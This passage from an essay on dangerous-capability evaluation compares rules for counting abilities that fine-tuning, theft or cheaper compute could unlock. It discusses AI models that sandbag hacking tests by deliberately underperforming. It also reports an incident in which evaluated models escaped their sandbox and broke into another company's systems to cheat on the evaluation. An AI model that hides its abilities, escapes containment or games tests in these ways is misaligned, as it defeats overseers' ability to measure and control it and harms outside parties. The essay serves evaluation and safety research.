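| A model that writes a correct laboratory protocol on 2% of tries | Counts | Does not count for novices, who can't pick it out | Counts as a 2% success rate | Tests with people choosing among protocols |
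| gpt-oss-120b after OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning | Counts, as would anything more that a bigger budget could add | Counts, and OpenAI judged the result to be below High | Does not count | Wider margin |

The as-deployed rule fares worst. It doesn't account for developers' existing practice of training away refusals before testing, and for open-weight models it assesses a version that an attacker has no reason to keep. It is better suited to checking whether the safeguards on a closed service work. The other three rules are harder to choose between.

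### With enough training, every model passes

Training has no natural stopping point. Given enough money, data and expertise, someone could keep training almost any large language model until it could help with weapons research. At the extreme, they would be building a new model starting from the old one's weights. A threshold that every model reaches can't help a developer decide which models to release. The Google DeepMind paper makes a similar point about elicitation in general, that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance and no clear place to stop.

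A defender of the any-change rule could limit it to changes too small to have taught the ability. This limit deals with the extreme case and fits the ordinary idea of a hidden ability. But attempts to measure how much a model learns have produced no sharp cut-off, and a size limit would not account for how hard the change is to make.

A high score after extreme effort is little help with a release decision, but a low score can set an upper limit on what a model can do. If a model stays well below a threshold after far more effort than any plausible attacker could make, the developer can stop there. OpenAI reasoned this way about novices and gpt-oss. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that even this limit can be too low, and calls how well elicitation works "a messy empirical question". A model might, for example, do best with strategies unlike anything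 in human demonstrations, or need more examples than the testers have. A low score is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the model is below the threshold.

### A model that needs no attacker

The access rule focuses on people who might misuse a model, but a sandbagging model can use its hidden abilities without them. Suppose a model can break into computer networks but deliberately does badly on hacking tests. It can use the ability as soon as it stops holding back, without anyone stealing its weights or paying for fine-tuning. A developer that considers only what outsiders could draw out of a closed model has no reason to test it with noise added to its weights, and might deploy the model internally based on a score that is much too low.

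CSIS discusses an incident that makes it hard to leave the model's own actions out of a threat model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The models were trying to raise their scores, so this was not sandbagging, but no human attacker had told them to break in.

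Supporters of the access rule can answer by adding the model to the list of actors. Any ability the model can already use would then count, whatever resources outsiders have. This seems to be the right repair, but the developer may struggle to apply it, because fine-tuning may raise the score of a sandbagging model and of a model that has gone through unlearning in the same way. The sandbagging model could have produced the higher score by choice, while the other model couldn't have restored its own knowledge unless someone gave it the means to retrain itself.

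Greenblatt and colleagues think their experimental results are more informative about intentional sandbagging than about ordinary failures of elicitation. Fine-tuning therefore seems to work best on sandbagging, the case that an access rule limited to outsiders would miss, at least if the model doesn't resist the training. A related reason for active elicitation, given in the Google DeepMind paper, is to verify that nobody has adjusted a model to fail its evaluations.

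The margin rule is a sensible fallback when a developer can't tell what caused a rise. The developer has to investigate and keep the model away from sensitive work until the rise is explained, but doesn't have to claim that the model was holding back.

### Stolen weights and falling prices

The access rule also depends on conditions that can change after the test. The Google DeepMind paper cites researchers who improved a model's results on a hacking benchmark up to twentyfold, using tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. A commenter on the forum post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* points out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because other people go on to specialise it and build tools around it. A reply adds that companies sometimes have specialised versions of their own and don't seem to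 test those either.

A threat model can include a thief, whose total price is the cost of stealing the weights plus the cost of the change:

c(thief) = c(theft) + c(e).

This means that better security may lower the model's counted score, because theft becomes more expensive and fewer thieves can afford it. A developer could then cite its security to argue that the model is below the threshold, and cite the low score to argue that it doesn't need better security. To avoid this circular reasoning, the developer can score the model as if thieves already had the weights, then treat security as one of the safeguards. The Google DeepMind paper similarly recommends testing models with no safeguards suppressing their capabilities.

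This rule would score every closed model as if it were open, even though theft is far from certain. But developers need not respond to both in the same way. If only a thief could use the dangerous ability, the developer can strengthen security and leave ordinary customers' access alone.

Falling prices are harder to plan for. If the cost of a change is c now and halves every h years, an actor with a fixed budget b can afford it after

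t = h × log₂(c/b) years.

The developer of a closed model can test again before then, but a developer that publishes weights has to consider the whole period in which attackers might still prefer this model to newer ones. Nobody has measured h for the perturbations in this field, and it may not be constant, because a single published recipe or finished set of modified weights can suddenly bring the price close to zero.

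### The cost of counting too much

Putting more effort into elicitation than an attacker would is cautious, but the Google DeepMind paper calls it "likely too conservative" and a poor use of effort. Over-counting capabilities can also block useful releases. As Zhang notes, open weights give researchers access and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and supporters argue that they help defenders check systems for weaknesses, though it is increasingly unclear whether that benefit outweighs the help to attackers.

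A high perturbed score may also overstate the danger. CSIS describes a study in which the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a leading model as for people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed multi-stage work.

Too many alarms could make people take thresholds less seriously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 models are truly dangerous and a test with very strong perturbations flags all 5 along with 40 others. Eight in nine alarms would be false, and managers might soon treat an alarm as a formality. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it has happened with AI thresholds. A related pressure is easier to document. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that clearly ruling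 out its next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". If developers have to act whenever they can't rule out a threshold, more models will count by default, whether or not anyone perturbs them.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of research priorities by more than 100 conference participants. They write that early precautions may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to act. They add that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins, so improving the tests would ease both problems.

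Over-counting often does little harm when a model is closed, because the developer can still release it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent, which it classed as High without definitive evidence. Open weights leave much less room for compromise, because nobody can attach a monitor to a downloaded copy or take it back. A developer that over-counts has to withhold something useful, but it can't correct the mistake if it under-counts. These risks are a good reason to prefer the access rule for open-weight models and to put real effort into describing the attacker.

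### What other models already offer

If attackers can already get an ability elsewhere, one more model that offers it adds little risk. CSIS says evaluation should centre on what a model adds to the tools an actor already has. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) accepts thresholds that start where a model surpasses what threat actors can already do, as long as evaluators agree on the level when they design the test rather than debating it after they see the results.

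At a budget of b, the added ability is

Δ(b) = (best score from this model for b) − (best score from any alternative for b).

Both sides of the comparison have to include perturbations, but OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss and not the rival models. Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to establish such a shared baseline.

The marginal-risk argument also has limits. Small increases in risk can add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned in their work on gpt-oss. If the alternative is a closed service, its owner may withdraw it or improve its safeguards, while published weights remain available. And the argument hardly applies to a model that might act on its own, because another company's untrustworthy model doesn't make this one safer to use.

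It therefore makes more sense to use marginal risk in choosing a response than in scoring the model. The developer first finds out what an attacker could get from its model, then considers what the same attacker could get elsewhere. The large companies' frameworks mostly follow this order.

### One model under all four rules

An invented example shows how far apart the rules can be. A developer has set its threshold at 60% on a test of a dangerous task, and the attacker in its threat model has $100,000. None of these figures comes from a real model:

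| Change to the model | Cost | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 35% |
| Brief fine-tuning on expert demonstrations | $20,000 | 64% |
| Long retraining on specialist data | $3 million | 82% |

The best alternative is an older open-weight model that reaches 64% after $25,000 of fine-tuning. In the first scenario, the developer publishes the new model's weights. In the second, the developer offers the model only as a closed service without fine-tuning, and stealing the weights would cost $2 million. In the third, the model is closed and has been deliberately underperforming, so it can already reach 64% whenever it chooses.

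| Rule | Open weights | Closed service | Closed service, model holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 82%, above the threshold | 82%, above | 82%, above |
| Access | 64%, above | 35%, below | 64%, above, if the model is one of the actors |
| As deployed | 35%, below | 35%, below | 35%, below |
| Margin, using the full gain from brief fine-tuning | 35% + 29 points = 64%, above | 64%, above | 64%, above |

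Only the access rule distinguishes the three situations. Its result for the closed service would change if the thief had more money. A state with $10 million could steal the weights, pay for the long retraining and reach 82% with $5 million left over.

The verdicts under the margin rule depend on how much of the perturbed gain the developer adds, which the rule doesn't specify. Adding the full 29 points gives the same score as the access rule for an open release, but it also puts the closed service above the threshold, even though the assumed attacker could get only 35% there. Adding half the gain gives 49.5%, which puts the model below the threshold in every column. A developer that uses the margin rule has to say in advance how it will convert a perturbed gain into a margin, or it can choose the conversion that gives the verdict it wants.

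The cost of the alternative then affects the developer's response. Publishing the weights would save the assumed attacker $5,000 but would not raise the score that $100,000 of brief fine-tuning can reach. The people who gained the ability would mainly be those with between $20,000 and $25,000 to spend, so the developer might reasonably publish. If the alternative had cost $400,000, publishing would give the ability to everyone with a budget between $20,000 and $400,000, including the assumed attacker, and the case for withholding the weights would be much stronger.

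If the alternative cost only $5,000, no sensible attacker would pay $20,000 for the same result, so the 64% would no longer count under a literal reading of "a price that actor would pay". Other developers could then apply the same reasoning to their own models, until none of them counted such results. It is safer to count what the attacker could afford and consider the cheaper alternative in the release decision.

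The long retraining costs 30 times the attacker's budget, but it may also become affordable later. If its price halved every year, the attacker could afford it in about 4.9 years, since log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9. If the price halved every six months, it would take about two and a half years. By then a closed service could have new safeguards or a successor, but copies of the published weights would still be in circulation.
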